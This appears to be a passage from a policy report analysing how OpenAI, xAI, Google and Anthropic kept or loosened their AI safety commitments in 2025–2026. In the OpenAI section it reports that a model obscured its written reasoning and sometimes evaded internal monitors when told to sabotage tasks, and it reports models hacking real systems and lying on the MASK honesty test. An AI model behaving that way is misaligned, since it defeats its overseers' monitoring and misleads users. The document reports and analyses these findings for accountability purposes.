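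The next step concerned Astra, which OpenAI says had no part in the hack. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It said it was pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, while work that met them could continue.

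On 18 August OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other workloads. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety.

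The dates suggest that OpenAI did not make the two-week pause under the Critical clause. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August, so it probably began by 4 August, before the company had decided that Astra might be Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, links the pause to the Hugging Face incident. The clause better explains why OpenAI stopped individual workloads and kept the largest run on hold after 7 August.

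OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later it declared that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after first raising the possibility. It initially restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

The evidence for the designation was strong but not one-sided. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's experts set the model to attack a widely used browser without giving it any ideas. Astra broke into a version that lacked some of the usual protections after 29 hours, and needed another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. But the security company Irregular, which ran separate tests, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that result, along with the words "many" and "all" in the definition,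 to argue that Astra fell short. It deserves some credit for not doing so, though the admission had also become much easier to make by then, because the large run had resumed and the safeguards were ready.

### Which parts OpenAI kept

| What the framework called for | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Halt further development | Not kept: OpenAI went on training and testing Astra on a smaller scale | Kept: OpenAI stopped the work that missed its new requirements |
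| Specify safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Doubtful: OpenAI described many measures in August, but set out no Critical standard as such | Kept: the new requirements were in place before the large run restarted |
| Sufficiently minimise the risk during development | Outsiders cannot tell, because the full safeguards report is internal | Kept, in OpenAI's own judgement |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Not kept: OpenAI was still planning the changes on 18 August | Not kept, though OpenAI had only said it expected to do this |

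The strict reading of the halt matches the ordinary meaning of the word, since a company that is still training a model has not halted its development. It also fits OpenAI's caution in February, when the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. The same approach would have required a halt on 7 August.

OpenAI's best defence is that the clause applies when a model reaches Critical, and the company made that finding only on 1 September, when it already considered its safeguards adequate and so saw no reason to halt. This isn't necessarily a trick, because the framework tells OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. But it means that a company can reach the threshold without ever halting, as long as it makes the formal finding after it judges its safeguards adequate.

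OpenAI's August post is fairly specific in places. For example, when the company's monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol undergoes reinforcement learning or testing that involves tools. An outsider could hold the company to a rule like that with the help of one informed employee.

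Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra respects security limits better than its predecessor, but is also better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. When testers told it to sabotage tasks, it could sometimes get past the internal monitors. OpenAI disclosed this weakness and still found the safeguards sufficient. A stricter judge might have applied the same words and found them insufficient.

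OpenAI therefore seems to have broken the promise most people thought it had made, to stop until the model was safe to work on, though it can reasonably argue that it kept the promise it wrote. It also went beyond the literal clause by giving up training time and building real controls, when a written standard might have been enough. It did not use the framework's escape clause for responding to reckless rivals, which would have required a public acknowledgement.

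### Tying hands and sinking costs

Whether a company keeps an inconvenient promise depends partly on the harm it would suffer for breaking it. James Fearon developed the standard theory of this harm, called the audience cost, to explain how governments behave in a crisis. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) describes a public stand-off between two governments, neither of which knows how willing the other is to fight. At any moment a leader can attack, back down or hold out, and the longer the leader holds out, the greater the political damage at home from backing down. A leader who would never fight therefore has reason to give in early, so the other side can treat each further day of holding out as some evidence that the leader is willing to fight.

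Being easy to punish helps a leader because it makes the leader's threats believable. Fearon thought this gave democracies an advantage, since voters can remove a leader who bluffs. For an AI company, the equivalent of voters would be customers, investors, staff and lawmakers who notice a broken promise and punish the company for it.

Fearon later distinguished two ways of making a message costly in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A leader can tie hands by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader fails to follow through, as with a public threat. A leader can also sink costs by spending resources up front that are gone whatever happens later, as when a government mobilises troops. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though this makes war more likely because the penalty is sometimes too large for them to back down.

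The Critical clause was an attempt to tie OpenAI's hands, while the two weeks of lost training were a sunk cost. The lost weeks are evidence of what OpenAI's leaders were willing to give up in the summer of 2026, but the company can't get them back, so they do nothing to stop it from racing ahead next year. A penalty for breaking the clause would still apply next year, even to new leaders who cared less about safety.

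### What vague wording does to the penalty

An invented example shows how much the penalty matters. Suppose a company has promised to halt under certain conditions. Its loss from halting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and it learns the figure only when the conditions arise. If it breaks the promise, it loses 30 in trust, sales and staff. It will halt whenever the loss from halting is below 30, so there is a 30 percent chance that it keeps its promise.

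If the wording is so vague that people recognise a breach only 40 percent of the time, the expected penalty falls to 12 (0.4 × 30), and the company keeps its promise 12 percent of the time. The average cost of the halts it carries out falls from 15 to 6. A reader who sees the company keep a vague promise therefore has reason to suspect that halting cost the company little.

Vague wording can also let a company keep its promise in part. Suppose a partial halt costs a quarter as much as a full one, and nobody can prove that it falls short. The company will choose the partial halt whenever it costs less than the expected penalty of 12, which means whenever a full halt would cost less than 48. It now seems to keep its word 48 percent of the time, four times as often as before, but it never halts fully. The strict reading raises roughly this suspicion about Astra. The most prominent coverage in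 August described a company that had paused, although Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

Money the company has already spent doesn't change any of these percentages directly, but money spent on safeguards can change them indirectly, since good safeguards make a halt shorter and therefore cheaper. OpenAI's work on isolation and monitoring may therefore make its next promise easier to keep.

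### Do audiences really punish?

Fearon assumed that audiences punish leaders who back down. Michael Tomz tested this with survey experiments in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). More than a thousand American adults read about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version, the president says that the United States will stay out, and it does. In another, the president threatens to use force and then does nothing. The invasion succeeds in both, so the only difference is the empty threat. Disapproval of the president was 16 percentage points higher among people who read about the threat. The penalty grew when the president had escalated further before backing down, and people who disapproved mostly worried about the reputation of the United States or its president.

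Sixteen points is a real penalty, but Tomz's respondents were given no excuse for the broken threat, and leaders usually have one. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested the effect of an excuse in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012). Respondents in their survey experiment were much more forgiving if they read that the president had backed down because new information showed that intervening would be a mistake than if they read no such explanation. The president's party made little difference.

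This matters for safety promises because the field changes so fast that a company can almost always point to new information. Anthropic explained its 2026 rewrite this way, saying that tests had turned out harder to interpret than expected and that pausing alone might make the world less safe. Those reasons may well be right, but a company without good reasons could have given the same ones, and most readers could not have checked them.

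Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard doubted that audience costs matter much outside surveys. In *The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound* (2011), they looked for them in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders rarely make threats clear enough to trap themselves, because they want room to manoeuvre. The public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said. Both points apply to AI companies. The Critical clause commits firmly to a halt but is vague about when it ends, as one would expect from a company that wants room to manoeuvre. Someone who uses ChatGPT at work probably cares more about whether Astra is useful and safe than whether its training should have stopped for longer.

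Kenneth Schultz's *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001) offers a reply to Snyder and Borghard, though it appeared ten years before their paper. Leaders who expect heavy punishment don't back down, so the retreats that historians can study mostly come from leaders who expected to get away with it. Audience costs could therefore be strong even if the record contains few punishments. The same bias affects any list of withdrawn safety pledges, because it leaves out the pledges that companies were too frightened to withdraw.

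### Four ways to pay for a signal

Fearon's two categories leave out costs that continue over time. Kai Quek kept both in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) and added two more. The sender bears instalment costs for as long as the commitment lasts. It bears reducible costs at the start but can later recover them, depending on what it does. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied Quek's four types to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

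OpenAI's conduct over Astra includes all four. Alongside the clause and the lost training time, the monitoring of its models is an instalment cost. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, and this continues for as long as OpenAI keeps the monitoring up. That makes it a better sign of continuing intent than a pause that has ended, but outsiders can't see how much computing power it uses. If OpenAI cut the monitoring to 5 percent, they might never know.

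The security work is closer to a reducible cost. OpenAI says it came at "great cost and delays to frontier research", but better isolation also protects the company from another embarrassing incident and lets it train more dangerous models. A company that cared only about revenue would have done much of it after July, so the work is weaker evidence of concern for the public than its cost suggests.

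Imbrie and his colleagues also compared OpenAI with Anthropic. They thought OpenAI's careful account of GPT-4's risks had made less impression than its earlier release of ChatGPT, which had spurred rivals to hurry. They wrote that Anthropic had sent a clearer signal by holding back its Claude chatbot until a similar product was on the market. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman reportedly complained to her about the comparison, so he evidently thought people were paying attention to these signals.

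### What companies have paid for retreating

Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause promise in February 2026 is the best test of what backing down costs, because the promise was famous and the company withdrew it openly. A financial penalty is hard to find. In May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and in November it began selling shares to the public. Some investors may have welcomed the change, since the promise could have stopped the company from selling its best products.

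Customers had little reason to punish Anthropic either. Audience costs arise only when the audience wanted what was promised, and a business that pays for Claude to write software gets the same service with or without a promise to pause. A large exodus of customers also seems unlikely given the May valuation.

At least some of the staff did want the policy, since they had joined because of it. Several safety researchers have broken with the company since the rewrite, but nobody has shown that the rewrite was the cause, and other events also gave them reasons. If Anthropic now has to pay recruits more, or loses some candidates to rivals, outsiders would not see it.

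The damage to Anthropic's reputation is easier to observe. When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, Axios reminded readers that Anthropic had once promised to pause and had "rolled that back". By then the retreat was almost six months old and had become the standard comparison. Few people mind, though, and many of them were already sceptical.

An older case shows a similar pattern. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. In May 2024 the two leaders of that work, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic. That October OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion.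 OpenAI lost staff and trust, but its investors apparently did not penalize it.

In 2018, protests by thousands of employees led Google to let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage lapse and to publish a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell about 7 percent the next day. Alphabet had just reported disappointing growth in its cloud business and much higher spending plans, which explain the fall better than an audience cost does.

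The events of August 2026 allow a rough comparison between a company with a promise to halt and one without. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic had found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests. OpenAI, whose promise was still in force, paused some of its training. Anthropic, which had withdrawn its promise six months earlier, told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. This fits the idea that a standing promise makes a company more likely to stop, because journalists and watchdogs could quote OpenAI's promise against it in July and had nothing comparable to quote at Anthropic. But this is only one pair of companies, and OpenAI's incident was more notorious. The two-week pause also seems to have started before OpenAI thought the promise applied.

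## xAI's numerical limit and Google's retesting rule: clear wording with open scope

OpenAI had room to argue about its Critical threshold partly because it had defined the threshold in words such as "many" and "well-defended". xAI and Google each had a more clearly worded rule, and the disputes over those rules were mostly about whether they covered the model at all. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put a numerical limit in its safety framework in August 2025, and about a week later it released a model that missed the limit by more than 20 percentage points. Google's framework has no number at the comparable point, but it has a rule about when to test a model again, and in February 2026 the company released an update that seemed to trigger it.

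### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February of that year, had placeholders where the limits should have been, such as "X%" for a test of virology skills. The finished framework, which xAI (2025) dated 20 August, had two real limits. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. And xAI's condition for "system deployment" was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". That is plain present tense with no hedge, which Zhu's ranking puts among the strongest wording.

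MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, its makers' summary, reports 1,000 public scenarios. The tester asks about a fact while giving the model a reason to lie, asks again neutrally to find out what the model believes, and compares the answers. A model playing a salesperson might deny that the manufacturer has recalled a product, then confirm the recall when asked without the role. xAI counts a lie only if the model's beliefs are consistent and its answer under pressure explicitly contradicts them. A model that scores 50 percent therefore lied in half of a set of situations built to tempt it, and its rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

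xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent for a new programming model. xAI said in its launch announcement that it had "quietly released" the model under a codename the week before, so some programmers probably had it at about the time xAI published the limit.

Gallagher reports that xAI justified the release by saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In the card, xAI doesn't mention the limit and argues instead that the score raises no serious concerns because it doesn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But it concedes that people can use the model that way, and says this is why it ran the general tests. It also suggests that its safety training may have contributed to the score by teaching the model to answer any request that didn't show clear intent to do something prohibited.

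xAI's reasoning has some merit, since a coding model has few occasions to mislead anyone about a product recall. The framework also allows that "for a particular modality and/or type of release" the benefits may outweigh the risk that a benchmark identifies. xAI could have said that it was using this exception and explained why. Without that, the natural reading of "system deployment" includes a coding model. Gallagher adds that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, and a coding agent that lies about whether its work passed a test could do real damage.

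Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, had criticized the limit itself, writing in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. If he is right, breaking the limit revealed little about how dangerous the model was, but it still showed how xAI treated its own rule. He told The Information, for *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025), that xAI was violating the policy and "trying to do so quietly". That is only partly fair, because xAI published the damaging score. But it did not connect the score to the limit, so readers had to open both documents to see the violation.

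### From a number to a judgement

Later models scored close to the 50 percent limit. Grok 4 Fast scored 47 percent when it reasoned before answering and 63 percent when it did not, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*. The first mode passes and the second fails, and the framework did not specify which one counts. Gallagher gives a figure of 49 percent for Grok 4.1 Thinking, which she calls an honesty rate but is evidently the dishonesty rate. xAI may have trained the model until it passed, which is the limit's purpose, or it may have been lucky. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) described a "modified version of the MASK dataset". If xAI's version is easier than the original, the limit is weaker, and an outsider would need the modified questions to find out.

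xAI kept the limit and the escape clause in its December 2025 framework, which it also declared to comply with California's new law, so a breach could now lead to a fine. By 30 June 2026 the limit had gone, along with every other numerical threshold. xAI (2026) now bases its final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

The June version improves on the earlier one by leaving less room to exempt a coding model. xAI says it will develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it requires the evaluations before any public release. Dropping a single benchmark that measured the wrong thing is also defensible. But xAI has given up an exact threshold, whose scope was uncertain, and its broader policy has no threshold that an outsider could check, so nobody could now write a headline like The Information's using only two of xAI's own documents.

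### Google's retesting rule

Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, organises its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, around critical capability levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company added no protections. An alert threshold below each level warns that a model is getting close. Under the framework, the company assesses the risks of a new frontier model for its first external release. It assesses later versions again if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". However, it need not repeat the steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate".

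On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. The Midas Project compared this with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, the standard model. The fairer comparison is with the earlier preview of Deep Think, which scored 45.1 percent according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. Although "material" is a vague word, a near doubling of the score clearly qualifies, and Google called the update a "major upgrade" in *The latest AI news we announced in February*.

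When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, the spokesperson mentioned "additional safety evaluations", which the company said had shown that the model was safe to release. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the Deep Think update. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) described the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's technical foundation. Gallagher infers that people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

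Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode", which the company says it carried out under its framework. So Google considered the change from 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro large enough for new tests. That is hard to reconcile with the first answer if the February update was already running on 3.1 Pro.

The answers can be partly reconciled. Google describes 3.1 Pro as "based on" 3 Pro, and the spokesperson may have meant no more than that. The company may also have been unwilling to reveal a product a week early. But being based on 3 Pro doesn't settle whether the rule applied to 3.1 Pro, because Google wrote the rule for later versions of the same model.

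Google's better defence is what it calls a safety buffer. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it builds before the next regular tests will reach the critical level. That assumption would justify relying on the old evaluations for a while, except in cybersecurity, where Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold. Google did run extra cybersecurity tests on 3.1 Pro, with and without Deep Think.

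The model reached no critical level in the tests. Its average on a set of AI research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27 times the human baseline, still below the alert threshold. Its hacking ability also grew, but Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google took computing costs into account. Nothing in the card suggests that the February update was dangerous. The card gives its month of publication but not the test dates, so a reader cannot tell whether Google had these results when it released the update.

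Google's earlier record is uneven. In April 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a model card, a week after the company called one "forthcoming". British lawmakers later called the delay "a troubling breach of trust", according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), though Google said it was fulfilling its commitments. That August, however, Google published a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, and in November it held back the first Gemini 3 Deep Think for safety testing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

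Two months after the February update, Google changed the rule. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a later version of a model needs a further assessment only if its performance has materially increased and Google believes the increase could "materially undermine" its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. The first answer from February would have been much easier to defend under this wording. In its list of changes, Google mentions only "more detail on our risk management process". One commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, rightly welcomed the text as a clearer account of when Google reassesses its models, but the new wording also gives Google more discretion.

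### What the number leaves open

A rule's threshold is the value or condition that triggers it, and its scope is the set of models, releases and moments it applies to. Companies tend to advertise thresholds, but the outcome of both disputes depended on scope.

| | xAI's limit, August 2025 | Google's retesting rule, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What crosses the line? | Lying on half or more of the MASK questions | New capabilities or a "material" gain in performance |
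| Which models? | Any "system deployment", with possible exceptions by type of release | Later versions of a frontier model, unless the old assessment is "still appropriate" |
| Who measures? | xAI | Google |
| When? | No date, though a condition for deployment implies a test beforehand | "Both before and after deployment" |

xAI put a number only in the first row of its rule, though the scope would have been easier to settle than the threshold. Nobody knows how much lying under pressure is too much, but xAI knew whether it meant to include coding models. It could have written that the limit applies to every model available outside the company, in each mode, from the first day of access, as measured by the public version of the test. In a rule like this, open scope is a stronger reason for suspicion than a vague threshold, because scientific uncertainty does not excuse it.

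### What silence should tell a reader

xAI also did not mention its limit beside the score, and Google did not publish results with the Deep Think update. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, show what a reader should conclude from such omissions. In these papers, unlike in cheap-talk models, the sender holds evidence that the reader can check, which the sender can withhold but not fake.

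Suppose a company has tested a model and the result is good, middling or bad, each equally likely. Readers would rate the model's safety at 90, 60 or 30 if they saw the result, and the company wants the highest rating. If every company stayed silent, readers would assume the average, 60, so a company with a good result would publish and get 90. Then only companies with middling or bad results would still be silent, and their average is 45, so a company with a middling result would publish too and get 60. Only companies with bad results would stay silent, so readers should rate a silent company at 30.

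Economists call this unravelling. No law requires companies to publish, but each has a reason to distinguish itself from those below it. The argument also applies to statements that are true but vague. A sceptical reader should assume the least flattering value they allow, and so take "below 50 percent" to mean 49. If a company says its tests "confirm that the model was safe to launch", the reader should assume they were the weakest tests anyone could honestly describe that way.

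### Why readers infer too little

People are less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, tested the theory in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or said nothing. The other player guessed the number. Guessers earned more for accuracy, and senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, senders should reveal every number above 1, and guessers who hear nothing should guess 1. In the experiment, senders revealed high numbers but often hid low ones, and guessers who heard nothing guessed too high on average, so senders earned more by hiding low numbers. Guessers became more sceptical when they learned the true number after each round, feedback that readers of safety statements seldom get.

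The same researchers studied unclear disclosure in *Complex Disclosure* (2022). Senders had to report a number from 1 to 10 truthfully, but could present it as a string of up to 20 figures that the receiver had to add up within a time limit. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time, and this worked because receivers made systematic mistakes and were overconfident about their sums. xAI's readers had to find a limit in one document and a score in another, though they did not have to do any arithmetic.

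The effect also appears outside the laboratory. Film distributors sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens, usually because it is poor. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo examined 1,303 widely released films in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012). Films withheld from critics earned 10 to 30 percent more at the US box office than otherwise similar films, apparently because some filmgoers drew no conclusion from the missing reviews. The study is observational, so distributors may have chosen to withhold films that would have done well anyway. But some AI customers may likewise draw no conclusion from a missing model card.

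### When silence is innocent

Unravelling depends on companies losing little by showing their evidence and on readers knowing that the company has it. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Robert Verrecchia, 1983) shows what happens when publishing harms the company. In the example above, suppose the harm is equivalent to losing 20 points, perhaps because the details would help rivals. A company with a good result of 90 still publishes, because the 70 it is left with is better than any rating it could get by staying silent. A company with a middling result stays silent, because it would be left with 40 if it published and gets 45 if it doesn't. Companies with middling results and companies with bad ones now both stay silent, so a reader who assumed the worst would often be wrong.

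Ronald Dye considered the other condition in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose that half of all companies have no test result yet and readers cannot tell which. Companies with good or middling results publish. The silent companies have either untested models, worth 60 on average, or bad ones, worth 30. There are three untested models for every bad one, so the average is 52.5. A company with a bad result can hide among those that haven't finished testing.

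AI developers can often appeal to the first kind of reason. xAI's 2025 frameworks allowed it to redact publications to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property. Publishing exactly how a model helped with a virus could be dangerous. Security justifies withholding a method or a transcript, but it doesn't justify withholding whether a test took place, when it took place, or whether the result exceeded the limit. Google could have given a date for its "additional safety evaluations" without helping any attacker.

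Google was probably not hiding bad Deep Think results, since the ones it published a week later were good. Unfinished tests or an unannounced product would explain the gap better. Readers who inferred from the silence that the model was dangerous would have been wrong, but Google may still have released it before finishing its tests. By October 2026 Google was publishing far more, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes independent external testing for each area of misuse. If the company leaves such results out of a later report, readers will have better grounds for suspicion.

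## Separate words for regulators, investors and staff: Anthropic's two frameworks and the lawsuits against OpenAI

The disputes over xAI and Google were about the scope of a single rule. Anthropic's critics complain instead that the company wrote a thin set of rules for the law and kept its detailed rules in a document no regulator can enforce. Since October 2026 Anthropic has also had to describe its dangers to investors, under laws that punish misleading statements much more heavily than California's AI law does. All three texts are public, but a false statement carries heavier penalties in some than in others.

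### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) in December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect. It said it would use the FCF to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and describe best practice even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. Both are still in use. Anthropic's summary of its commitments, updated on 23 July 2026, describes them side by side, and the RSP has reached version 3.4.

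| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Tiers of capability for cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research |
| Required safeguards | A description of Anthropic's approach, with no binding safeguard attached to a tier, according to Gallagher | Protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3, and a delay in two unusual situations |
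| Room for discretion | Anthropic chooses the safeguards, but must follow its own text and justify material changes within 30 days | Anthropic judges most of the conditions itself, and its board can change any part after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Who can enforce it | California's Attorney General | Nobody outside the company |

The FCF covers more kinds of danger than the RSP, which has no threshold for hacking even though Claude models broke into real systems during tests in 2026. Anthropic says it assesses hacking separately. It could hardly leave hacking out of the FCF, because SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

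The RSP is stronger on safeguards, because it makes some of them mandatory. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, concludes that Anthropic has a detailed policy that is not legally binding and a legally binding one that is "vague and discretionary". She thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with the FCF, because Anthropic designed the document to be easy to comply with.

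She is right about the structure, but the law still covers some of what Anthropic says under the RSP. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies wherever a company makes them. If Anthropic claimed in a Risk Report to have a safeguard that it lacked, the Attorney General could act, even though only a voluntary policy requires the report. But the ban does little about a promise that the company made sincerely and later dropped.

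Anthropic also has a reasonable argument for keeping the documents separate. If the RSP had been legally binding in 2024, the company could have been fined for finishing a round of tests three days late, and a sensible lawyer would have told it to stop publishing deadlines. A voluntary document lets it set targets it might miss.

Anthropic's announcement of the FCF could still have misled people. Anthropic wrote that by formalising transparency practices, SB 53 ensured that "these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". "These commitments" are the practices the law requires, such as publishing a framework. A reader who knew Anthropic mainly for its promise to pause might have thought that the law now protected that promise too. Two months later Anthropic openly dropped the promise, and SB 53 did not apply because the promise was in Anthropic's other framework.

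### What New York and the European Union add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that state legislators first passed barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law drops that ban and, like California's law, requires companies to publish a framework and follow it. Companies must report a safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that one has happened, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess developers and publish yearly reports. The penalty for a repeat violation is up to $3 million.

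The EU's Code of Practice is more specific about content. Signing it is voluntary, but it helps companies meet duties under the EU's AI Act that are compulsory for developers of the most capable models. Signatories must define tiers of risk, state which safeguards each tier needs, and send the EU's AI Office a report on a model by the time they put it on the market. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), written for an imaginary developer and drawn mainly from the Code, attaches safeguards to each tier, a link that Gallagher finds missing from the FCF.

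The Code may already have changed what Anthropic writes. It names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's description of the FCF in December 2025 included the first three. By July 2026 it also included manipulation.

However, the Code requires a company to publish only a summary of its framework, and only where publication helps reduce the risk. The AI Office may therefore have a fuller text than the public does, so a public document that lacks detail is weak evidence that the regulator's version does too.

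The penalties also differ. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. A year at that rate would make the maximum European fine about $2 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of revenue at the same rate.

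### Does legal force make companies write less?

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have legal texts that are less specific than their older ones. OpenAI left its disputed misalignment rule out of the framework it wrote for California, and xAI dropped its numerical thresholds about six months after first declaring that its framework complied with the law.

The law cannot explain all of this. Anthropic weakened the RSP in the same period, although no regulator could enforce it, and competition was pushing every company in the same direction. The fine is also too small to deter them. If legal force does make companies cautious, it is more likely because a lawsuit would let the state demand internal documents and give critics an official finding to quote. The law also led companies to cover new subjects, such as hacking in Anthropic's case. Evidence from three companies can at most suggest that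 a binding text covers more topics and promises less about each.

California had considered a stricter approach. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the governor vetoed a 2024 bill on frontier models and then convened experts to work out a new policy. Gallagher thinks legislators could pass a law only by building on what companies already did. Holden Karnofsky, who led the RSP's rewrite, had hoped for something like this. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if governments became serious about AI risk, they might treat voluntary policies as a "floor" for regulation. Companies must now have a framework, but each still decides how much to put in it.

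Gallagher's remedy comes from accounting, where companies do not write the standards that auditors check them against. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of detail may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set good technical rules. The two views are compatible if an expert body writes the rules. Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark once proposed roughly this, with governments setting the outcomes and licensed private regulators competing to work out the methods.

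Anthropic has asked for stronger law, which is evidence that it doesn't simply want to promise as little as possible. In June 2026 it urged Congress not to override state AI laws unless Congress passed rules at least as strong as the strongest in Anthropic's own proposal. In March the White House had recommended that Congress override those laws without requiring safety frameworks. If Congress did that, the FCF would lose its legal force in California, and the European rules would be the main legal check left on what Anthropic writes.

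### What investors can sue over

US securities law allows shareholders who lost money to sue over a company's false or misleading statement, but it does not require the company to be safe. The statement must have been material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have thought it important. For most statements, shareholders must also show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A company can be liable even for an innocent mistake in the documents that accompany a sale of new shares.

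Courts dismiss claims about puffery, which is optimism so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. "We are committed to safety" is the typical example. Courts usually ask whether anyone could prove the sentence false, which is close to this report's test for a commitment.

A case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, shows both halves of the rule. In 2018 Google discovered a fault in its social network, Google+, that had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of people, and did not tell the public. In its next quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that the risks it had already described, which included such problems, had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over those reports, because warning that something might happen can mislead if it already has. It threw out the claims about Alphabet's general statements on privacy,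 which it considered too vague to support a lawsuit. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

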